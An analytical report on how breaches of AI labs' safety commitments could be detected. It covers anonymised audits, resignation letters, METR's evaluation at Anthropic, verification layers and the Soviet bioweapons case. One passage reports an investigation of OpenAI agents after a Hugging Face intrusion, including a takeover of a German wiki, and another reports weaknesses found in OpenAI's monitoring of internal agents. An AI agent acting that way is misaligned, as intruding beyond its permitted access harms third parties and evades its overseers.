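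The strength of the protection depends on a number, δ (delta), between zero and one. If the lab tries to work out from the audits whether a particular report exists, its chance of detecting a real report can exceed its chance of a false alarm by at most δ, whatever method it uses. The audits can therefore raise the lab's chance of guessing correctly by at most half of δ. If the lab started out thinking it equally likely that the engineer had or hadn't reported, it could be right at most 55% of the time with a δ of 0.1, and at most 75% of the time with a δ of 0.5.

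More noise protects the engineer better but sends the auditor to the wrong lab more often. The next table applies Richter and Kusner's formula to two labs, one cheating and one honest, in a programme of twelve monthly audits. It shows the chance that the first audit goes to the honest lab if all the reports are about the cheating one.

| Protection | One report | Three reports | Ten reports |
|---|---|---|---|
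| Strong (δ = 0.1) | 45% | 35% | 10% |
| Weak (δ = 0.5) | 24% | 2% | Almost zero |

With strong protection and a single report, the auditor does little better than picking a lab at random. This is a serious problem for joint limits between labs, because the breaches with the fewest witnesses produce the fewest reports, and those witnesses also need the most protection. An older method, in which the auditor ignores the reports with some fixed probability and picks a lab at random, does even worse. Richter and Kusner prove that with strong protection, this auditor would visit the honest lab at least 40% of the time, even after a hundred reports about the other one.

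A visit to an honest lab wastes time and money but needn't cause a false alarm. If everyone knows that the auditor chooses labs partly at random, a visit is only weak evidence of guilt. The lab then has little reason to be embarrassed, and rivals have to wait for the auditor's findings before they can conclude much.

The protection has other limits. If the engineer files three reports, it becomes three times weaker, and at the strong setting her employer's best guess could rise from 55% to 65%. The method also does not protect her from a computer log showing that she opened the relevant file. It requires an auditor whom staff trust and labs must admit, so it would supplement formal verification but could not replace it. Richter and Kusner tested it only in simulations because they could not obtain data from real audits.

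### Resignations that warn the public

Some people who leave a lab warn the public without reporting anything that an auditor could check. On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, published his resignation letter. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, and that staff at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

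The letter attracted wide press coverage. It didn't mention a broken commitment, a model or a date, so neither a regulator nor a rival could have acted on it. The line about pressure might describe a specific decision Sharma objected to, or the ordinary strain of working at a fast-growing company.

Jan Leike's complaint about computing power and Kokotajlo's account of the GPT-4 test in India were more useful because each contained a fact that others could check.

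A vague warning can still be useful if it prompts a reporter to start calling people. It may also be all that a former employee can safely say. Someone who has seen a lab secretly break a safety commitment, but wants to respect a confidentiality agreement, might write much the same warning as someone who has seen nothing and has general worries about the future. A rival lab that treated every such warning as evidence of a breach would have many false alarms, but if it ignored them all, it might miss a real breach. To find out whether the writer had seen one, it would have to ask them, and the answer might well contain a trade secret.

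## A treaty without inspectors: the Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people in violation of a treaty that had no inspectors. This makes it a severe test of the idea that a breach with thousands of witnesses should be much harder to hide than one known to five people.

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere, and its draft included on-site checks. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed the checks, along with a ban on research. The two governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological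 weapons, but could still work on vaccines and other defences. At the end of 1971, just before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet weapons programme.

### How the Soviet Union hid the programme

Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that the Soviet leadership set up in 1973 and 1974. Outsiders knew it as a civilian enterprise that made medicines and vaccines. In *Nuclear blindness*, Christopher Davis (1999), a former British intelligence officer, gives the fullest estimates of its size. He writes that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. At its height Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people, and the Defence Ministry's own laboratories another 15,000, though far fewer knew what the programme was for. Some of the sites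 were workshops and garages, and an obituary in The Irish Times, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, mentions only several thousand scientists and technicians.

The Soviet authorities limited what each person knew about the programme, much as AI labs now do with their most sensitive projects, but far more strictly. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that the programme was classified above even the nuclear weapons programme because biological weapons, unlike nuclear ones, were illegal. Staff needed a special "F clearance". Even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know how the armed forces planned to use the weapons.

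In compulsory briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, justified the work to scientists who understood it by saying that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found this crude, but others may have believed it. Davis said in the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that some of the staff probably didn't know the treaty existed. They could have described every experiment in their laboratory without realising that the work breached it.

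### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces what followed through declassified American documents. The first public report came six months later, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés. It gave few details and put the deaths in the thousands. Early in 1980 the same newspaper reported that an explosion at a secret military installation had released anthrax and killed about a thousand people. American analysts went back to satellite images from the previous spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city.

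The newspaper correctly reported the disease, month and source, but its death toll was about fifteen times too high. The explosion it reported probably didn't happen. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

The Soviet government replied in March 1980 that people had eaten contaminated meat. American intelligence never believed this, but several respected scientists thought it could be true, because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the revolution and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA asked to review the evidence, noticed that it came mostly from second-hand accounts by Soviet doctors. An American professor who lived in Sverdlovsk at the time had seen nothing unusual.

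A leak from Compound 19 would not have proved that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, since the treaty allowed research on defences and a vaccine laboratory also needs live anthrax. The United States had also weakened its own credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, eventually found that charge unsubstantiated, which gave people reason to doubt what US agencies said about Sverdlovsk. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their account of the outbreak at meetings in the United States, and the following year Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

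Meselson changed his mind after he was able to visit. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but in 1992 and 1993 his team interviewed families, read gravestones and obtained notes that local pathologists had made at 42 autopsies. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where 66 of the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction for most of Monday 2 April, and the first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. The spores had therefore come through the air from the military site.

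The study by Meselson and colleagues appeared fifteen years after the outbreak and still didn't settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. It estimated that the site had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, an amount small enough to have come from defensive research. American weapons experts thought the release must have been pounds. The study's map showed where the anthrax came from, but only somebody who knew the building could say what people were making there. Alibek said they were producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

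### What the defectors added

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Davis, who helped to debrief him, told Frontline that British intelligence already had "quite a lot of the bones" but little detail about the weapons. Pasechnik explained that the institutes belonged to a single secret network, that the work had continued uninterrupted since the early 1970s, and that part of it was meant for attacking whole populations with diseases such as plague. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

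A witness like this could help in three ways that the evidence from Sverdlovsk could not. He knew the purpose of the work, and that purpose was the difference between a legal vaccine laboratory and an illegal weapons plant. His questioners could keep asking him new questions for months and compare his answers with the evidence they already had. He could also tell them which sites to ask to see.

Even so, the two governments moved slowly and in private. President George Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta five weeks after the defection and did not mention the programme. The future of Germany was at stake, and Gorbachev was losing his hold on power. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Soviet files to date the first joint protest to 14 May 1990, though Leitenberg puts it in March and Davis in April. The files also show how hard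 it was for Soviet officials to be more open. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected, the Foreign Ministry backed down within a week, and two party officials complained that the diplomat responsible had "no right to disclose" anything. The day after the protest, a member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, sent Gorbachev a misleading history of the programme.

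American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet leadership about the programme as many as fifteen times up to July 1991. Leitenberg concludes from Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew of the programme and denied it anyway. The Soviet government let a small team visit four sites in January 1991. The team had two weeks and could not take its own photographs. The hosts had cleaned everything, and they could refuse to show equipment on grounds of commercial secrecy. Davis saw that the steel door of a test chamber was covered in dents, which suggested explosions to him. When he asked about them, he was told that workmen had hammered the door to make it fit. The visitors left more suspicious but without a confession.

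Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 after seventeen years in the organisation. In *Biohazard*, he says he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of its activities. The Soviet Union had already dissolved, and in February Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, told Bush privately that the accusations were true. He said so publicly in a newspaper interview in May. Yeltsin promised to end the programme, but in September, after further defections, Britain and the United States said it was still going on. Russia then agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors. Talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that there was ever an offensive programme.

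Some of what insiders and their debriefers reported was probably wrong. Davis wrote in 1999 that before 1985 the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles with plague warheads ready to launch. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the programme, found no evidence of such a weapon. The central charge was correct, but a government that planned its defences around the missiles would have been preparing for a threat that probably didn't exist.

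### Fourteen years and seven months

The treaty took effect in March 1975, so the breach began then at the latest.

| Date | What came out | Who learned it | Time since the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | A rumour of a germ accident | Readers of an émigré newspaper | 4 years 7 months |
| October 1989 | An insider's account of the whole network | British and American officials | 14 years 7 months |
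| May 1992 | Yeltsin's admission | The public | 17 years 2 months |

The detection lag depends on what counts as learning of a breach. American officials were convinced by 1980 that something illegal was going on in Sverdlovsk, but they couldn't convince sceptical scientists and had no idea of the scale. Pasechnik's arrival is therefore the better end point, which makes the lag 14 years and 7 months. The public waited longer. The Spectator (1993) said that no British publication had named Pasechnik before its own article that January, more than three years after he arrived.

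Zilinskas calls Pasechnik the programme's first defector. If the workforce averaged half its peak of 65,000, its members had worked about 470,000 person-years before one of them told the West about it. A large breach can therefore stay secret for a long time, at least in a police state.

Western governments also made the programme easier to hide. Davis recalls that after 1972 they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and moved experts to other jobs, and that in 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". Davis is defending his own profession, but historians agree that the intelligence was poor. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, quotes their description of the 1970s reports as "meager and often of dubious value".

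### The country that kept its word

The lack of inspectors also hurt the United States, which had actually closed its programme. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet spies never found a secret American programme, but the KGB kept telling scientists that one existed.

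The Americans were partly to blame. From 1965, the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research through a double agent. After Nixon's announcement, they used the agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons programme. The White House found out in 1971 and stopped the operation. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the false information did not cause the Soviet expansion, although the Soviet files he had seen couldn't settle the question.

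The United States therefore could not persuade the Soviet Union that it was complying, even though it had a free press and nothing to hide. The Soviets expected Americans to keep secrets as well as Soviets did, so the silence of American insiders proved little to them.

### Rotblat's duty to report

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, wanted to make informants a deliberate part of arms control. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) defines the term as monitoring a treaty by non-technological means, with the help of the whole community. For a future ban on nuclear weapons, Rotblat proposed that each country that joined pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report any violation to an international authority. A citizen who told foreigners about a secret bomb factory would then be obeying the law instead of committing treason.

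Rotblat built on proposals from the 1950s and 1960s. One would have offered asylum to informants and their families. Another, from the physicist Leo Szilard, would have made an accused government pay the informant a million dollars, which it would get back if the report proved false. Rotblat doubted that rewards were wise, because they might encourage false reports. He also wanted scientists' organisations to keep a register of experts and notice when one changed jobs or stopped publishing, since a secret project has to recruit specialists. An AI lab's rivals could watch for the same signs, but researchers now change jobs so often that most moves would not point to a secret project.

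Rotblat's evidence that people would come forward was a 1958 poll in six democracies, in which 84% of scientists and engineers said they would report a violation, compared with 69% of other people. Saying so to a pollster carried no risk. Rotblat also argued that a nuclear violation would need so many specialists that one of them would probably report it early. The Soviet biological programme needed thousands of specialists too, and none is known to have exposed it for over fourteen years. Rotblat would have replied that they had no law to protect them and nowhere safe to report. He conceded that the method would be weaker in dictatorships and never proposed that it replace inspection. Russia has since made it a crime to reveal anything about the old programme, the opposite of what he proposed.

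Rotblat also worried about hoaxes. A government that planned to cheat could flood the authority with false reports until nobody took any report seriously, and a lab could do the same to a scheme for reporting broken AI limits. He proposed ignoring anonymous reports and checking the good faith of everyone else. That would keep out many hoaxes, but also true reports from witnesses too frightened to give their names.

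Mordechai Vanunu's case shows what could happen to such a witness without Rotblat's law. Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, gave the Sunday Times photographs he had secretly taken there. The newspaper had experts examine them and published its story in October 1986, revealing a much larger arsenal than most outsiders had assumed. Unlike the reports from Sverdlovsk, his account came from a named insider with pictures. Before the story ran, Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. The arsenal he revealed did not violate the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, because Israel had not joined it. His disclosure also came late, since Israel had probably had nuclear weapons for almost twenty years.

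### What carries over to companies

An AI lab has much less power over its staff than the Soviet state had. An engineer who dislikes what her employer is doing can resign, whereas Pasechnik had to abandon his country. She doesn't risk 18 years in prison, though she could lose her job and her shares and be sued.

An AI lab employee who knows of a breach can also move to another company in the field, which may be one that the breach harms. Soviet biologists could work only for the state, and had to defect to reach the other side. Even if only a few hundred employees knew of a breach, several of them would leave each month at the rate people leave OpenAI.

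The press matters too, as events in Sverdlovsk suggest. Local doctors and pathologists had had doubts since 1979, and some had kept notes. Once Gorbachev had relaxed censorship, a Moscow weekly investigated, and in August 1990 it blamed the military site. Reporters in California don't face such censorship and could have started asking questions in the first week.

In other ways, a lab could hide a breach more easily. Labs have real commercial secrets, which Biopreparat only pretended to have, and could cite them to refuse almost any question. The Soviet programme needed factories, test ranges and a workforce the size of a town, whereas a few people could put a finished model to work during an agreed waiting period. Using the model early is also unlikely to cause an accident that exposes the breach, like the Soviet anthrax leak that killed sheep 50 kilometres away.

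Managers could also argue, as the KGB did, that a rival has already broken the agreement. Staff who believe this may see their own breach as self-defence, and without inspectors nobody can show them that they are wrong.

The promises also cover much shorter periods. If a breach at an AI lab came out a hundred times faster than the Soviet one, a rival would hear of it after about 53 days, while the shortest waiting period in Amodei's proposal is 60 days.

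## Outside evaluators and proposals for formal verification

Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff could ask for internal figures, compare them and question the people who produced them, and nobody had to break a contract to answer. A reporter with one source is limited to what that source knows. METR's work gives a fair idea of what formal verification at a frontier lab would be like, although it measured a rate of progress rather than checking whether the company had kept a promise.

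### What METR saw and how it measured progress

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people, for a total of roughly half a year's work for one person. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. It took no payment, but it used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

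*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own estimates of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could still turn down individual requests, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

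METR's main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR estimated that scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

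The unreleased models affected the result because they make it hard to argue that progress jumped once with the Mythos model and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public releases could argue this. Anthropic also told METR when each model had become available to most of its employees, so METR could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the others.

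Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. An engineer who moved from Anthropic to a rival could have said that research felt much faster, but she could hardly have told a factor of 1.3 from a factor of 3, since even METR, with far more data, could not rule out either.

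Readers can at least check whether METR's estimate fits with what Anthropic's staff say about their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) does this with a simple model. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. The model assumes that more computing power and better methods had each supplied half of progress. If only the methods sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery requires nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them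 about 12 times faster. The two figures are close, but Cotra's is very uncertain, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the redacted details were confidential and could help its competitors speed up. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the published assessment, and METR had the right to tell readers when a redaction mattered to its findings.

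METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause of the current pace. A rival lab therefore has METR's conclusion and a list of subjects, and must decide how far to trust METR. This is still better than relying on one anonymous source, because METR signed its work, described its uncertainty and stated where the gaps were.

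Anthropic also dropped one planned check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked this kind of information in 2024. Its members knew how many chips they had, but not the total from which their promised 20% was to be calculated. An evaluator with access to both numbers could have quickly settled much of that dispute if the promise had specified how to count.

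### METR's disagreements with Anthropic's own reports

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa compares this with the report's private version, which METR was able to read. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

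Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but few readers would have guessed that the company's estimate was so close to the line. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

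Anthropic later moved closer to that view. It first told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not METR's findings.

If an employee had leaked the 1.97 figure to a newspaper in August, Anthropic could truthfully have replied that it thought its estimate was probably too high, and readers could not have told how much the discrepancy mattered. METR, however, could read both versions of the report, look at the underlying data and ask the staff about it.

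METR had found a different kind of fault with Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even without this error, METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much, and it judged the report's evidence inadequate. It still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that the model couldn't do such research. A disgruntled employee might well have leaked the miscounted answer without mentioning those tests.

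METR, however, published its doubts about the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date they concerned. That is longer than the longest initial waiting period Amodei has proposed, which is 90 days. In this case, though, nobody was waiting for METR's answer before deciding whether to resume training. Formal access does not by itself ensure timely reporting, but an agreement between labs could require an evaluator to report a suspected breach within days.

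### A shorter look inside OpenAI

The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion in July was much more limited. METR calls its investigation "brief". METR and Redwood Research had to reconstruct one incident afterwards, using records that OpenAI gave them. That arrangement can produce a good account of the incident, but it gives the investigators no right to look for others. Researchers outside METR and Redwood found the takeover of the German wiki.

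METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and found weaknesses.

### Promises to admit evaluators and auditors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reported that a team from METR had begun receiving the employee-like access that Amodei promised in September. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees have desks in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. Anthropic can still require redactions.

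Anthropic decides which outside evaluators to admit, and it has admitted some but not others. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

The companies' promise in the White House accord to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator now has a deadline. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January, so some auditors may start work before those standards are set.

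An auditor under the accord will not necessarily help a rival lab. The accord sets no joint limit on training that an auditor could check, and nothing made public so far entitles one signatory to see an auditor's findings about another.

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the labs socially, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one team member had been discussing a job with the company and received an offer. The person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

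I think the point about authority is much harder to answer than the one about friendships. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor for asking awkward questions, because the supervisor's power comes from the state. METR depends on Anthropic for its access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Labs that agreed on a joint limit could give an evaluator more authority by choosing it together, admitting it to every lab on the same terms and making its removal a breach of the agreement.

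### What a layer of verification is

Baker and colleagues divide the task of verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI into four parts. For the work a lab declares, a verifier must establish whether the lab's models and their outputs came from that work, and whether those models, data and code meet the rules. The verifier must also check for undeclared work, both in known data centres and in hidden ones. A layer is a set of methods that covers all four parts by itself, so if one layer fails, another should still catch the breach.

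Three of the six layers rely on devices. Security features built into AI chips could record what the chips have done. Network taps could copy the data passing between chips, so that a verifier could compare it with what the lab declared. The third layer combines power meters and similar sensors with partial reruns of the declared work on separate, secure computers.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days available over 90 days. A lab might declare work that took 600,000 of them, and a verifier might confirm that the declaration is accurate by rerunning short, randomly chosen stretches of the work. If the power meters suggest that the chips were busy for 850,000 chip-days, the lab has to explain the other 250,000, which would be enough to keep nearly 2,800 chips running for the whole period.

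When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, many of these technologies did not exist yet or had not faced a serious attempt to defeat them. The chip features depend on suppliers whom a rival might not trust, and the sensors still had unsolved technical problems. The remaining three layers rely on people. The table shows how one of them, a whistleblower programme, could cover all four parts without any devices, and the last column gives examples of employees.

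| What the verifier has to establish | Physical or technical evidence | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| The declared models came from the declared work | Chip records, or a partial rerun | Engineers who ran the training |
| The models, data and code meet the rules | Tests on the declared models | Safety testers |
| Known data centres did no undeclared work | Network taps and power meters | Technicians and people who schedule the chips |
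| No hidden data centre exists | Satellite images, as a supplement | Builders, suppliers and finance staff |

Reports under such a programme would be narrow and non-public, unlike the leaks and resignations of 2024. Staff would have permission, and perhaps an incentive, to tell the verifier about a breach, but they would not be publishing their employer's secrets.

### How interviews could help

Verifiers can interview a lab's staff without waiting for a witness to come forward. A verifier might separately ask five engineers what they worked on in the second week of January. To hide a forbidden project, the engineers would all need to tell the same false story, and it would have to fit the chip schedule and the power bills. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to reveal breaches through such inconsistencies, and perhaps one day through better lie detection, though they warn that governments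 or companies could abuse that technology. How well interviews work depends on how many of the people involved can lie without getting caught.

Regular interviews would also make it harder for a witness to keep quiet. An engineer who knows about a breach can normally say nothing without feeling that she has done wrong, but if a verifier asks her directly, she has to tell the truth or lie. And if the verifier sees all 200 people in the research department every month, her manager can't infer from her appointment that she reported anything. Richter and Kusner's partly random audits protect witnesses similarly.

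The interviewer can also recognise a breach that the witness doesn't. Some of the Soviet scientists who worked on biological weapons had probably never heard of the treaty, but an inspector who knew its terms could have recognised the breach from their answers. Similarly, a technician could mention that 3,000 chips were in use in January without knowing that the lab had promised to leave them idle.

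The layers that rely on people are less independent of each other than those that rely on devices. If interviews and a whistleblower programme each missed 30% of breaches for unrelated reasons, together they would miss 9%. But a lab that gave a secret project to a few loyal people would probably defeat both, so together they could still miss close to 30%.

### Breaches that leave little physical evidence

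Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Much of what the labs discussed in 2026 could require less computing than that. During a waiting period, a lab may presumably still use its new model for work other than AI research. Power readings can't show whether the model is designing experiments or correcting the company's billing software. Chip records might show which model was running, but a verifier would have to read its output to learn what it was doing, and that output could be among the lab's most valuable secrets.

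Restrictions on research would be even harder to check with instruments. A new way of training a model may begin with a conversation between two people and a few small experiments, well below the scale Baker and colleagues had in mind. Their scheme could detect the large run that eventually used the idea, but only after the forbidden research was finished.

Meters and taps work only in data centres that the verifier knows about, so a lab might avoid detection by putting chips in an ordinary industrial building, spreading them over many sites or renting them through another company. Satellite images can help to find a large building with unusual cooling equipment, but they don't show who is renting the machines inside. An accounts clerk who pays the bills could reveal that.

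For now, secret research needs human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although staff described early "signs of life". If that changes, fewer people will witness secret research, where physical evidence is weakest.

Witnesses and devices are of little help if nobody can tell what would count as a breach. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk too readily about "verifying" and "auditing" when companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Her objection is strongest against a claim such as "our model is safe" and much weaker against a promise not to start a training run before 1 March.

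### Evaluators depend on what a lab shows them

A company that controls an evaluator's access can mislead the evaluator. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. A lab with a secret project could leave it out of the files it shares, or keep the evaluator away from the people who know about it.

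An evaluator has one advantage over a reporter here, because a refusal to cooperate can itself be informative. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors under nuclear agreements may presume that an uncooperative country is hiding a violation, and that an agreement can define the refusal as a breach. When Anthropic dropped the check on its computing power, it broke no such rule, and METR could only report the fact. If a joint limit had required the check, rivals could have responded at once without proving what the numbers would have shown.

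Insiders matter most to formal verification when the evaluator doesn't know what to ask for, because then there are no refusals to learn from. Pasechnik told British officials which Soviet sites to ask to see, and an employee could tell an evaluator that a project called Juniper is missing from the list. For that to work, staff need to be able to speak to the evaluator without a manager present and without fear for their jobs. Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI, which he says was over how he communicated with METR, may have made that harder.

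### How much an inspector needs to know

Anthropic objects that publishing more would show its rivals how to go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This is a serious argument even for people who care only about safety, because a report that helped every other lab speed up would defeat the purpose of pacing.

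A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment. Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. He argued that the reasons for not publishing the material did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

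Byrne's distinction between publishing a secret and showing it to someone in confidence also applies to rival labs. An evaluator could examine the evidence at each lab and tell the others only whether that lab had kept to the limit. The secrets would still be at some risk, because an evaluator who works in two labs learns about both and may later take a job at either. Long-term restrictions on where evaluators can work would reduce that risk, but might make it harder to recruit people who understand the research.

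How much an evaluator has to see depends on what the labs have promised. METR needed some of Anthropic's most valuable information because it was trying to explain how fast the company was progressing. Checking a limit on the overall pace of progress would require much the same information and would probably lead to disputes about redactions. An evaluator checking that a lab had waited 60 days before using a new model for research would need the date training ended, records of where the model had run and what it had worked on, and private conversations with some of the staff. The evaluator could then tell the other labs only whether the lab had complied.

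## How likely and how soon a breach comes out

The table compares six cases by the six links between an insider seeing a breach and a rival learning of it in time. Nobody knows whether any rival learned of a breach privately, so each lag ends at publication, except the Soviet programme's, which ends on the day an insider told British officials.

| Case | Promise | Who knew | How it came out | Detection lag | Accuracy | Links that failed |
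|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment team | A fifth of the chips OpenAI had secured | At least 25 people | Resignation, then press leaks | 6 to 10 months | Right about the shortfall; OpenAI disputes the breach | Recognise, tell, in time |
| GPT-4 test in India | Safety board review before release | Unknown | Former employee, by name, to the press | Over 18 months | Right, despite Microsoft's first denial | Tell, believe, in time |
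| GPT-4o tests | Safety testing before release | Unknown | Anonymous press leak | 60 days after launch | Right; both sides agreed on the facts | Recognise, in time |
| Astra's design | None | Unknown | Anonymous press leak | Unknown, probably months | Apparently right; some retellings exaggerated | Recognise, believe, in time |
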